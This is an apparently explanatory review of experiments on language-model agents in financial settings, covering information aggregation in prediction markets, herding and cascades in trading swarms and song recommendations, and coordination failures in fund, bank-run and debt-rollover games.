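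In a larger, preregistered study of six new announcements, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts fixed and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted an average of 21% of the orders from one model to another, and 14% when they repeated the study with different wording. The same models gained under both wordings for only three of the six announcements. The effect on buying was more consistent. Before the comments, agents bought about six more shares per market than they sold, and afterwards the difference was close to zero. The comments also made the text longer, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of opinion.

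### Why the prices say little

The first of these studies provides almost no evidence about prices, because its program placed standing orders to buy 300 shares at 99.5 and to sell 300 at 100. Over all 25 rounds combined, the agents in any one market tried to buy at most 94 shares and to sell at most 94, so they could not exhaust the standing orders. Every recorded price fell between 99.5 and 100.

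These deep orders also mean that the fifteenth agent to act sees nearly the same market as the first, with the price at most half a point different and slightly fewer shares on offer. Taking turns therefore gives the agents little more information than moving simultaneously would. The experiment can show that copies of a model respond alike to news, but it is a weak test of whether they respond to one another's trades.

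The preregistered study replaced the standing orders with a market maker that moves its price by 5 cents for each net share the agents buy or sell. A net purchase of six shares raises the price by 30 cents, which later agents can see. But the shares have no stated fundamental value, so the researchers can't tell whether these moves make the price more or less accurate. They also analyse the orders by model, not by position in the queue, so the analysis doesn't show whether early purchases led later agents to buy.

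Li and Bandyopadhyay do offer a formula for how participation could affect accuracy. Suppose that the price error is a weighted average, with a weight of one quarter on the errors of outside traders and three quarters on those of the language models. Let every group's error be independent, with a variance of 1. If three models trade equally, the variance of the price error is

(1/4)² × 1 + (3/4)² × 1/3 = 0.25.

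If only one of the three models trades and takes the full three-quarters weight, the variance is (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. Even if that model's error variance were half as large, the result would be 0.34, still higher than when three less accurate models trade. The formula still allows selective trading to make the price more accurate, if the models with the largest errors are the ones that stay out.

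### One trade against a scoring rule

Testing whether agents learn from earlier trades requires an asset whose value the researcher knows and private clues that reveal that value only when combined. Galanis (2026) built such a market in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. Three agents take turns in a fixed order. Each turn counts as a round, so each agent gets one, two or three turns in a market of three, six or nine rounds. They trade Yes shares, which pay £1 if the answer to a question is yes and nothing otherwise, and No shares, which pay £1 if the answer is no and nothing otherwise.

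The agents trade with an automated market maker, a program that always buys and sells at a price set by a formula. This one uses a logarithmic scoring rule:

price of Yes = e^(0.01Y) / (e^(0.01Y) + e^(0.01N)),

where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares the market maker has sold. Before any trade both are zero, so the price is 0.50.

Suppose the first trader thinks there is a 75% chance that the answer is yes. If it buys 110 Yes shares, the price rises to e^1.1 / (e^1.1 + 1) = 0.75. Because the price increases gradually as it buys, the trader pays about £69 in total, or 63p a share on average. If the answer is yes, the shares pay £110 and the trader makes about £41. If the answer is no, it loses the £69.

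The trader has no reason to buy more, because the next share costs slightly more than the 75p it thinks that share is worth. An agent that wants to maximise its expected profit from the current turn should therefore move the price exactly to its own estimate. The next agent can then read that estimate from the price. The program tells each agent how far various trades would move the price, so the agents don't need to work out the formula.

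### When the price gathers what the agents know

The answer depends on three independent signals, each equally likely to be Yes or No. Galanis tested four versions. In the first three, each trader sees one signal. In the very hard version, each sees the other two traders' signals but not its own. The last two columns give the share of markets in which the final price was within 0.1 of the correct value. The January 2026 figures are for the four teams with the strongest models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The April 2026 figures are for teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

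| Version | The answer is yes if | Correct price after turns 1, 2 and 3 | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hard version, all three signals are Yes. The first trader sees a Yes and should set the price at 0.25, the chance that the other two are also Yes. It would have pushed the price to zero if it had seen a No, so the second trader can infer the first signal. The second trader also sees a Yes and should raise the price to 0.50. The third can infer both earlier signals and, with its own Yes, should raise the price to 1. Even the April teams managed this in only about half of their markets.

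The perfect score in the medium version is weak evidence that the models can interpret earlier trades, because the third trader's own signal is No, which settles the answer by itself.

In the very hard version, the third trader has to learn from a trade that did not happen. All three signals are again Yes, so the correct answer is no, but each trader sees two Yes signals and can't tell whether its own is the third. The third trader can work it out by supposing that its own signal is No:

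- The first trader's price of 0.50 shows that the second and third signals aren't both No. If they were, two Yes signals would be impossible and the price would be zero.
- The second trader would see the third signal's No and conclude that its own must be Yes.
- It would also see that the first signal is Yes, so it would know that exactly two were Yes and raise the price to 1.

The second trader left the price at 0.50, so the third signal must be Yes, and the third trader should push the price to zero. The puzzle is well known. The January models could describe it when Galanis asked, but he found no sign in the agents' comments that any of them had recognised it.

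On the very hard markets, the newer, stronger models made fewer confident mistakes but did not extract more information from the trades. The share of these markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% across all twelve January teams to 10.4% in April, while the share that ended near 0.50 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%.

Results from the hard version may also overstate what some models learned. Galanis used the same three signals in every run of a version, so a model that simply leans towards yes will seem to succeed when the answer is yes. The weaker January models ended near 0.75 in both the hard version, where the answer was yes, and the very hard version, where it was no.

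### Early and late turns

Profits depended on the order in which the models traded. In the January markets, the first trader lost an estimated £58 on average and the second lost £100, while the third gained £20. If all three had traded correctly, they would have gained an average of £9, £14 and £52, with the last trader gaining the most because it has the most information. The size of the third trader's lead over the second is less certain, since its statistical significance depends on how the analysis groups the markets.

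The last trader also has unusual power over the final price. Each trader starts with £1,000, and moving the price from 0.50 to almost 1 costs about £920. The last trader can therefore override all the earlier trades, whether it knows the answer and corrects their mistakes or is badly mistaken and undoes the good ones. No single agent could do this if traders had less cash or if the price responded less to each trade.

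An early mistake can still mislead the last trader. In the hard version, if the first trader misreads its Yes signal as a No and pushes the price to zero, a third trader that trusts that price will conclude that the answer is no, even though its own signal is Yes. This resembles an information cascade, except that one bad trade is enough to start it.

Galanis set the opening price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and found no significant effect on average accuracy. Agents were right to ignore the opening price because it carries no information about the signals, so this result doesn't show that they would also recover from a misleading first trade. Galanis did not replace a trade to test that.

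Letting the agents post public comments made no detectable difference to accuracy, although honest comments would have revealed the answer. The comments suggest that the agents didn't reason about their place in the trading order. An agent can no longer lose money by disclosing its signal after its last trade, yet the first and second traders were barely more open on their last turns than at other times. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and disclosure rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the prompt said that the market would last nine rounds. The third trader always acted in those rounds, so part of the rise may reflect its position.

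### Markets with a random turn order

*When AI Meets Finance (StockAgent)* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early sequential market with 200 agents and two stocks. In each trading session, the agents place their orders one at a time in a newly drawn random sequence. The official price changes only at the end of the session, to the price of the last trade. If that trade is unusual, it could therefore set the price that all 200 agents see next, regardless of how many earlier trades took place at a different price.

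The simulation used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0, both long out of date, in separate markets. The GPT agents were optimistic and the Gemini agents pessimistic. Over ten days, the reported price of the first stock was 55.70 in the GPT market and 23.46 in the Gemini market, compared with an initial valuation of 26 to 27. Because there was only one market per model, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from chance in the turn order.

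In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, one randomly chosen agent acts at each step, and most of the 1,000 agents follow fixed rules. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decides only whether its agent buys or sells, while rules set the order's price and size. The agent can't decline to trade, so the selective trading that Li and Bandyopadhyay found can't occur in this market.

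The prompt includes the highest and lowest prices the market has ever reached. When researchers added these agents to the rule-based ones, later returns tended to be lower the closer the price was to its all-time high, as in real stock markets. The rule-based agents alone did not produce this pattern. An early trade may therefore also keep its influence through the prompt, because a single purchase at a record price stays in every later prompt as the all-time high, even after the price has fallen and the agent that paid it has stopped trading.

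## When do agents copy one another?

To separate herding from correlated trading, a researcher has to compare agents that can see one another with the same kind of agents acting alone, given the same news, prices and instructions. Any similarity among the agents acting alone comes from shared inputs, so copying can explain only the additional similarity that appears when agents can see one another.

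Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, compared agents that could exchange messages with isolated agents, using 200 agents that traded practice accounts at live US share prices. In one communicating group of ten agents built on Opus 5.5, all ten bought the semiconductor stock TSM. All ten agents in an isolated Opus group bought it too, five of them at the same price in the same second, so buying the same stock doesn't by itself show herding. Among DeepSeek agents, five of ten bought TSM in isolation, compared with nine or ten in three of the four communicating groups. Copying could therefore explain four or five purchases in each of those three groups, though chance could explain some of them.

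Correlated trading can also contribute to herding. If five copies of one model read the same article and buy, a later agent that treats those trades as five independent opinions will overestimate the evidence.

### What sharing did to a trading swarm

Fayaz and colleagues used four models, each with five groups of ten agents. Every agent managed its own $100,000 account for seven trading days, from 1 to 9 October 2026. The groups differed in what their members could share:

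- Isolated agents shared nothing.
- On a competitive board, agents posted messages to the group and saw how their own returns compared with the group's average.
- On a collaborative board, they posted messages and saw a team score.
- On a board with pings, they could also wake a particular colleague with a request.
- With peer memory, they read one another's published notes but sent no messages.

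Trading was asynchronous, and the practice orders did not move prices. Agents could therefore influence one another through text but not through the market.

The researchers measured diversity by how much of their money two accounts in the same group held in the same stocks, leaving out SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large US companies.

| Model | Overlap when isolated | Overlap when agents could communicate |
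|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 30% to 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 20% to 44% on the three boards, 11% with peer memory |
| Opus 5.5 | 18% | 31% on the competitive board, 15% and 16% on the two collaborative ones |

The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, held almost only SPY at the end of the week. Sharing was associated with less diversity for DeepSeek and on Grok's boards, but not consistently for Opus. In Grok's peer-memory group, at least five agents wrote that their colleagues' stocks were crowded or that they would not copy them, so seeing what others hold can also lead agents to choose different stocks.

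The effect on returns is less clear. Together the accounts gained 0.62%, while SPY gained 1.86%. The two worst groups lost $17,418 and $19,748 on semiconductor stocks, nearly 2% of each group's money, and every member took part. The two best groups could also communicate, but they lost only $163 and $4,197 on those stocks. Shared holdings made a group's members gain or lose together. With one group per condition and seven days of trading, the experiment can't show whether sharing raises or lowers returns on average.

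### Words spread faster than trades

The start of each trading day provided a finer test of copying. The program launched the agents from a queue whose order changed daily. Two agents that started less than a minute apart could not see each other's morning posts, but an agent that started much later could see the earlier one's. In either case, the two agents had access to the same news, except for anything that arrived between their starts.

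An agent that could see a colleague's post was 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from it. Agents that started together shared such phrases in 14% of cases, which shows how much common wording arises without copying.

For trades, Fayaz and colleagues subtracted the same comparison in isolated groups to remove the effect of starting later. They estimated that seeing a post raised the chance of making the same trade by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to 9.3. The interval includes zero, so they detected no effect, but the test could have missed a moderate one because pairs of communicating agents made a matching trade on only 21% of mornings.

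Trading rules spread more slowly. On 2 October, an Opus agent posted a plan to halve its holding in a semiconductor fund on any day when the fund fell more than 2% behind SPY while other parts of the market surged. Five other agents in its group restated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten agents in the group had adopted it before the next trading day. Only one Opus agent outside the group used the rule, so the agents probably copied it from one another.

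All ten agents in a different Opus group decided to react if the extra interest on risky corporate debt reached 3.5%, and three said they took the figure from the board. But nine of the ten agents on Opus's competitive board also chose 3.5%, although no post there mentioned it. The three agents may have taken the figure from the board, as they said, but they would probably have chosen it anyway.

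Communicating agents also sold together more often. Fayaz and colleagues found that in communicating groups, 40% to 91% of sales came within half an hour of another group member selling the same stock, compared with 14% to 53% in isolated groups. Each of the 16 communicating groups had a higher share than the isolated group with the same model. The overlap in holdings may explain part of this difference, because agents can only sell the same stock if they both own it.

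### Songs with a visible score

Copying was much stronger in a simpler task without prices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended songs. Each agent had an invented age, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. It then left, and the next agent took its turn.

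For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In eight, each of 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In the last eight, agents also saw these counts, but with the most recommended songs at the top. Agents that see no counts in effect move simultaneously, so the experiment comes close to comparing simultaneous and sequential protocols, though outside a market.

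The main measure was how far the songs' shares of all recommendations moved away from their shares in the independent world:

D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) / q(i)),

where p(i) is song i's share when agents see counts and q(i) is its share when they don't. With only two songs, a move from an even split to 90% and 10% gives D = 0.37, and no change gives 0.

Visible counts shifted the shares for all 13 models, even with the titles in random order. Sorting the list by popularity shifted them further for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hashemi and colleagues tested only these two strengths of influence. Cascades appeared at the weaker one, so they start at some lower strength, which can't be determined from this experiment.

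Counts also made the results much harder to predict. A song could dominate one world and do poorly in another, even though both had the same model and songs, whereas independent agents produced almost the same shares each time.

More capable models copied less. With sorted lists, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its D was −0.85. GPT-5's D was about the same as that of people in Music Lab, the 2006 experiment on which this one is based, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as high.

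The researchers compared the first and second halves of each world to see whether cascades corrected themselves. Among people, downloads moved closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 worlds. Their correlation with independent taste rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 with sorted lists. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. The models might have corrected themselves in a longer run. The comparison with people is rough because they listened to different songs, chose how many to hear and downloaded songs instead of recommending them.

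The task differs from a market in ways that favour copying. In Avery and Zemsky's model, a rising price can stop a herd, but songs have no price that rises as they gain recommendations. Agents gain or lose nothing by their choices, and nobody takes the other side, as a seller would. There is also no correct answer, so choosing a popular song that an agent would not have picked independently need not be a mistake. The prompt asked whether to recommend songs to others, so an agent could reasonably treat popularity as evidence.

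Agents also strayed less when they could read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four. An agent choosing among thousands of stocks can likewise examine only some of them, and popularity may determine which ones.

### Traders with a private signal

Hansen and Lee (2025) reached almost the opposite result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

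An asset is worth either 0 or 100 and starts at a price of 50. Traders receive a white or blue signal, which points to the right value 70% of the time. In each period, every trader states what it would do with a white signal and with a blue one. The program then picks one trader to act, and a market maker updates the price.

Another way to isolate herding is to ask an agent what it would do with each of the two possible signals, keeping the news, price and trading history the same. An agent that would buy with either signal is ignoring its own information. If most earlier trades were purchases, it is herding.

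The experiment had two versions. In one, everyone knows that news has changed the asset's value, so traders should always follow their signals. In the other, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of any news and moves the price too little, which can make herding profitable. In a revised version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) report these rates, averaged across Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro:

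| Decision | People, news certain | Models, news certain | People, news uncertain | Models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal and doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herds | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trades against the earlier majority with either signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Makes the same trade with either signal when earlier trades are balanced | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
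| Doesn't trade with either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The models never herded, and people rarely did. In Hansen and Lee's main comparison, cascades make up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and around 20% of people's, but these figures include trades against the crowd as well as herding. They had to estimate by simulation how the human cascades divided into herding and other types.

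The models' independence was not a sign of skill. In one session, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and passed once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, the values implied by the signal alone. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal. With a blue signal it chose to sell, estimating a gain of 32, when the expected result was a loss of 21.

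Ignoring history also explains why the agents traded against the crowd. Once the price has risen above 70, an agent that ignores history values the asset below its price whatever its signal, so it sells. When news was uncertain, herding was the best choice in 37% of decisions, but the models did not herd in any of them.

With a prompt that stated when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee then used these rates to simulate long markets. Agents given this prompt usually brought the price to the right value faster, but a few cascades that began with wrong signals kept the average error from disappearing.

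The result also depended on the signal being easy to read. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong and Llama 3 began to herd, while Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected.

In a conference discussion of the paper, Haoyang Liu asked what would count as private information for a real AI trader, since almost everything it reads is public. He also suggested that finance professionals who help train the models may have taught them not to herd (*AI and Financial Stability*).

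### Why the results disagree

The traders had prices and the song agents did not, but that difference can't be the main reason the song agents copied. Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50, as in the basic cascade model. Herding was the best choice in 38% of decisions there, and the models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

The quality of each agent's own information is a better explanation. The traders had a signal with a stated accuracy and could calculate a value from it with one line of arithmetic. The song agents first had to choose from titles alone, and the counts were the only figures that suggested which songs were good. The two experiments also had no models in common, and a session lasted eight trades in the trading experiment and 720 turns in the song experiment.

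A researcher could test this explanation by giving the song agents a private rating of known accuracy, or by not telling the traders how accurate their signals are. Real trading falls between the two experiments because prices respond to purchases, but news seldom arrives with a stated chance of being right. The 2026 paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more under market stress.

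### How history guides expectations

Past choices can matter even when they reveal nothing about quality, because agents may use them to predict how many others will join in. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?*, had six agents built on Qwen models decide simultaneously whether to attend a conference. An agent's payoff from attending is

θ + βN − p,

where θ is its personal benefit, from 1 to 6, N is the number who attend, p is the cost and β measures how much each attendee adds. An agent should attend if it expects a payoff of at least zero. It can't see the others' current choices, but in the repeated version it sees how many attended before.

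Without a record of past choices, the agents' forecasts of attendance were scattered and bore little relation to the cost. With β at 0.25 and a constant or steadily rising cost, their forecasts moved towards the theoretical answer, though some remained too high. When the costs came in random order, the forecasts did not converge. The record therefore helped only when the agents could find a pattern in it.

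With β at 0.75, the agents' forecasts stayed high despite the record, which Liu and colleagues call "AI optimism". The agents sometimes expected more than six people at an event for six, which is clear evidence of this. The paper's other main example is weaker. It is a case with a cost of 5.99, where Liu and colleagues say theory predicts one attendee and the agents expected about four. But if everyone expects four, the agents with benefits of 3, 4, 5 and 6 all have a reason to go, and exactly four attend. By the same formula, expectations of one, two or three would also come true. When several expectations can be self-fulfilling, early attendance may determine which one the group settles on, even though nobody learns anything about the conference from it.

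### Which position has the most influence?

The song experiment gives the most direct evidence on position. Hashemi and colleagues tested whether the recommendations of later agents or people correlated more closely with the choices of the first 30 in the same world or with the songs' popularity in the independent world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The second comparison used all recommendations in a world, including those of the first 30 agents, but this makes little difference because they were only 4% of the total.

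| Population | First 30, random order | Independent taste, random order | First 30, sorted list | Independent taste, sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

For language models, early choices were usually a better guide than independent taste. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B with sorted lists, the correlation was 0.998 for the first 30 agents' choices and 0.118 for independent taste. People relied on early choices to that extent only when the list was sorted.

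These figures don't separate the first agent from later ones. The second agent already sees up to four songs with one recommendation and the rest with none, so many of the first 30 may also have been copying. The trading swarm adds only individual cases. In one, a DeepSeek agent published an old report of an attack as fresh news, and another agent repeated it within three minutes. A third agent corrected it soon afterwards, but the DeepSeek agent kept the false version in its notes for the rest of the study.

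The earliest visible choices therefore have the most influence when later agents have little information of their own and can see which way the others are leaning. If later agents rely on their own signals, as Hansen and Lee's did, acting early brings no such advantage. Influencing later choices also does not always influence the final price, which the last trader in Galanis's market could override.

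None of these studies replaced an early choice and reran what followed. This would be easy to do in the song experiment. A researcher could add a few invented recommendations for one song, before the first agent in some worlds and before the hundredth in others, and compare how many real recommendations the song then received.

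## When do withdrawals by cautious agents become a run?

Unlike a herding agent, an investor in a run may know that the fund is sound. It withdraws because, if enough others withdraw, too little will be left for those who stay.

### Ten investors and one fund

In a hypothetical example, ten investors each hold one share in a fund. Each can redeem its share for 1 or stay. Staying pays 1.2 if at most three investors redeem and nothing otherwise.

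Under the simultaneous protocol, this game has two equilibria in which each investor either stays or redeems with certainty, and none could gain by changing only its own choice. In the first, all ten stay and receive 1.2 each, and an investor that redeemed instead would get 1. In the second, all ten redeem and receive 1 each, and an investor that stayed instead would get nothing. The second is a coordination failure because all ten would be better off in the first.

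An investor should stay only if it thinks there is at least an 83% chance (1 / 1.2) that no more than three of the other nine will redeem. If each of the nine redeems independently with probability 25%, that chance is almost exactly 83%. An investor that thinks this probability is slightly higher than 25% should therefore redeem, even though it thinks each of the others will probably stay.

Now suppose the investors decide in turn and see all earlier decisions. If at most three have redeemed when the last investor decides, it stays and collects 1.2. The ninth investor can predict this, so it stays under the same condition, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier investor. By this backward induction, all the investors stay if they reason correctly and trust the others to do the same.

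After three mistaken redemptions, the next decision is pivotal, because a fourth redemption makes staying worthless. The damage depends on when the mistakes happen:

| Who redeems by mistake | Total payoff if the next investor stays | Total payoff if the next investor redeems |
|---|---|---|
| Investors 1, 2 and 3 | 11.4 | 10, because the last six also redeem |
| Investors 7, 8 and 9 | 11.4 | 4, because the first six have already stayed and get nothing |

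If the tenth investor makes the fourth redemption, it gives up only 0.2, but the six who stayed lose a total of 7.2. A late decision can therefore do the most harm in this game, unlike in an information cascade.

Taking turns also protects the group only if the investors trust one another to avoid mistakes. If the first three redeem, the fourth receives 1.2 for staying only if all six later investors stay. It should redeem if it thinks each of them has more than about a 3% chance of redeeming by mistake.

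The theory of runs comes from work on banks. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that the same bank can have both a calm equilibrium and a panic equilibrium. In the model from *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005), each depositor receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of the bank's prospects. The model has a single equilibrium, in which depositors run when the prospects fall below a threshold.

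### Thirty investors deciding at once

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested AI investors in a mutual fund with a similar structure. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can redeem and 20 always stay. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that money, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, staying pays

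(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ measures the fund's prospects on a scale from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is always better. Above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), staying is always better. Between these values, "all stay" and "all redeem" are both equilibria.

The researchers compared 30 copies of DeepSeek R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, with 30 Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. A Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action pays at each level of θ, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. It sometimes tries an action at random, but less and less often as training continues. In this study, each payoff changed the estimate as follows:

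new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff.

The algorithms trained for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 runs. Each language model answered one prompt in a separate call, with three repetitions at each of 25 values of θ. Both kinds of investor moved simultaneously, and the study had no sequential version.

When one action was always better, both the learning algorithms and the language models chose it. In the range with two equilibria, the learning algorithms all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. At that threshold, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if it expected each of the others to redeem with probability one half. In this range, some of the language models redeemed and others stayed in response to the same prompt.

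To find out why, Anand and colleagues had another language model analyse each investor's written reasoning. At θ = 0.55, the investors that expected the others to choose the best joint outcome stayed. The rest redeemed because they expected the others to play safe, gave both actions equal odds, or considered only the worst case. The investors disagreed mostly about what the others would do, not about the arithmetic. When the researchers extracted each investor's figure for how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable, the averages matched the theory almost exactly.

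This evidence is limited, partly because the model that sorted the reasoning received a list of standard categories in advance. The split was less damaging than a full run. At θ = 0.55, if half of the 30 investors redeem, those who stay receive 0.98 instead of 1.1.

A June 2025 draft of *Ex Machina* reports that OpenAI's 4o-mini and o3-mini, like DeepSeek's model, failed to coordinate over part of the middle range when selling assets was very costly. When selling was cheap, the OpenAI models' choices were close to the best joint outcome.

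The wording of the prompt also mattered. When the prompt replaced the fund with an abstract choice between Action A and Action B, DeepSeek's model was less likely to choose the equivalent of redeeming. The paper suggests that references to money bring out a caution the model acquired in training.

### Caution learned from bad luck

The learning algorithms became much more cautious when the fund could default, with its investments returning 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return is the same as before, so an investor that cares only about the average should make the same choices. The language models did so, but the algorithms kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, well into the range where staying pays more on average whatever the other investors do.

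For example, at θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average when nobody redeems. If an algorithm has learned this figure and five defaults in a row follow, its estimate falls to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. It then switches to redeeming, receives 1 every time and rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. The probability of five consecutive defaults is only 1 in 3,125, but a long training period offers many chances for such a streak. Psychologists of learning call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also avoid a cold one.

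Further tests support this explanation. When investors received 0.75 instead of nothing after a default, with the average return unchanged, the algorithms stopped redeeming at a value of θ about 0.2 lower. When all investors could redeem and the fund paid them in a queue until its money ran out, the algorithms kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.95.

In the 2025 draft, a single learning algorithm redeemed too often under default risk even when there were no other investors. The mass redemptions may therefore look like a panic but have much in common with correlated trading, because each algorithm learns the same excessive caution from its own losses. But redemptions by the others also make staying invested less attractive.

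### When investors know less

The language models coordinated better when each received its own signal of θ, which could be up to 0.05 too high or too low, instead of its exact value. Goldstein and Pauzner's theory also gives investors private signals of this kind. With the study's numbers, it predicts that investors redeem when their signal is below about 0.57.

At θ = 0.55, all 30 language models reasoned that the others would follow a threshold of this kind. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, depending on their signals. The formula predicts about 22 redemptions on average, so this round had fewer than predicted, although the overall pattern was close to the theory.

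*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the study for the ECB's research bulletin, suggests that private information could remedy the lack of coordination. However, the longer prompt may have helped because it described a well-known problem from game theory, which some of the models explicitly recognised. A prompt that described the same signals in everyday language could show whether the signals themselves help. The researchers tested an everyday description only in the version without signals, where the models behaved much as they had with the formula.

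### Runs that unfold over several rounds

In these experiments each language model decided once, so none could respond to a run in progress. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, let agents decide repeatedly in three games:

| Game | Who decides | Cautious choice | Payoff if the group succeeds | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors, in each of 12 rounds | Withdraw and receive 1 | 1.114 for staying | The bank runs out of money or owes more than its assets will be worth |
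| Debt rollover | 8 creditors over 7 rounds, with two loans first falling due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7 | Demand repayment, which pays 1.02 in round 1 | 1.149 for waiting until the end | The borrower runs out of money or owes more than its assets will be worth |
| Crowdfunding | 15 backers, in each of 9 rounds | Keep the money and earn 3% a round | 1.15 for pledging | The project does not launch by round 9, and backers get their pledges back |

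In each round, the program queries the agents from the same state, so they decide simultaneously. It then settles all payments and publishes the new totals, which the agents see in the next round. The bank run is therefore a simultaneous game played repeatedly. In debt rollover, later creditors can also see how much earlier ones withdrew.

The researchers tested seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3. All the agents in an episode were copies of one model. Each model played five episodes of each game under each of four conditions, for a total of 35 episodes per game and condition.

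In the baseline condition, agents could not communicate or make agreements. The other three conditions let them commit their money:

- With paid offers, the bank, borrower or founder promised extra money to agents that bound themselves for a period.
- With unpaid contracts, the bank, borrower or founder asked for commitments without paying, and agents could leave after one round's notice.
- With coalitions, the participants organised themselves and could see what other members had committed. They had to give notice before leaving and could not rejoin.

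The share of episodes that ended in failure was:

| Game | Baseline | Paid offers | Unpaid contracts | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Hesitation did the least harm in the crowdfunding game, because an agent that waits does not use up money the others need. In the baseline, the pool held an average of 6.3 of the required 14 units after the first round, but most projects still launched later. Claude Sonnet 5 accounted for five of the eight failures.

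No model was consistently safe or unsafe. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never lost a bank but failed all five baseline episodes of debt rollover. Claude Sonnet 5 lost all five banks in the baseline and none with coalitions, while GPT-5.6 Terra lost all five in both conditions. Each case had only five episodes, so the differences between models are rough. A model that failed none of its five episodes could plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 43%.

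The failure rate was high in the baseline and stayed high when Fu and colleagues gave the bank more cash and better assets. With those changes, 17 of 20 banks failed across four of the models.

### Where the failures begin

In debt rollover, 26 of the 29 baseline failures happened before round 4, when the borrower's first assets mature. Only four of the eight creditors can act before then.

The game's published parameters show why so few creditors can cause a default. If both creditors who are due in round 1 demand repayment, the borrower owes them 2.04 and has only 0.20 in cash. To raise the other 1.84, it must sell assets with a final value of 2.63 at 70% of that value. Its remaining assets are worth 6.87, slightly less than the 6.89 it will owe the other six creditors, so it defaults. If only one demands repayment, the borrower stays solvent. The same calculation for rounds 2 and 3 shows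 that a second repayment at any point before round 4 causes a default.

A creditor that waits in round 1 is safe, because at most one creditor can leave in that round and the borrower survives. It can then collect 1.04 in round 2 instead of 1.02 in round 1. Fu and colleagues do not report how many failures began with a demand in round 1, but any creditor that made one gave up money without reducing its risk.

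The bank fails after losing about 8.5 of its 15 units of deposits. It pays out at most 3.75 units per round, so even a complete panic cannot bring it down before round 3. Fu and colleagues found that baseline withdrawals moved the bank towards the 8.5-unit limit from the opening rounds, but they did not identify a pivotal depositor. Their program saves the full state after every round, so a replacement test could start from those records.

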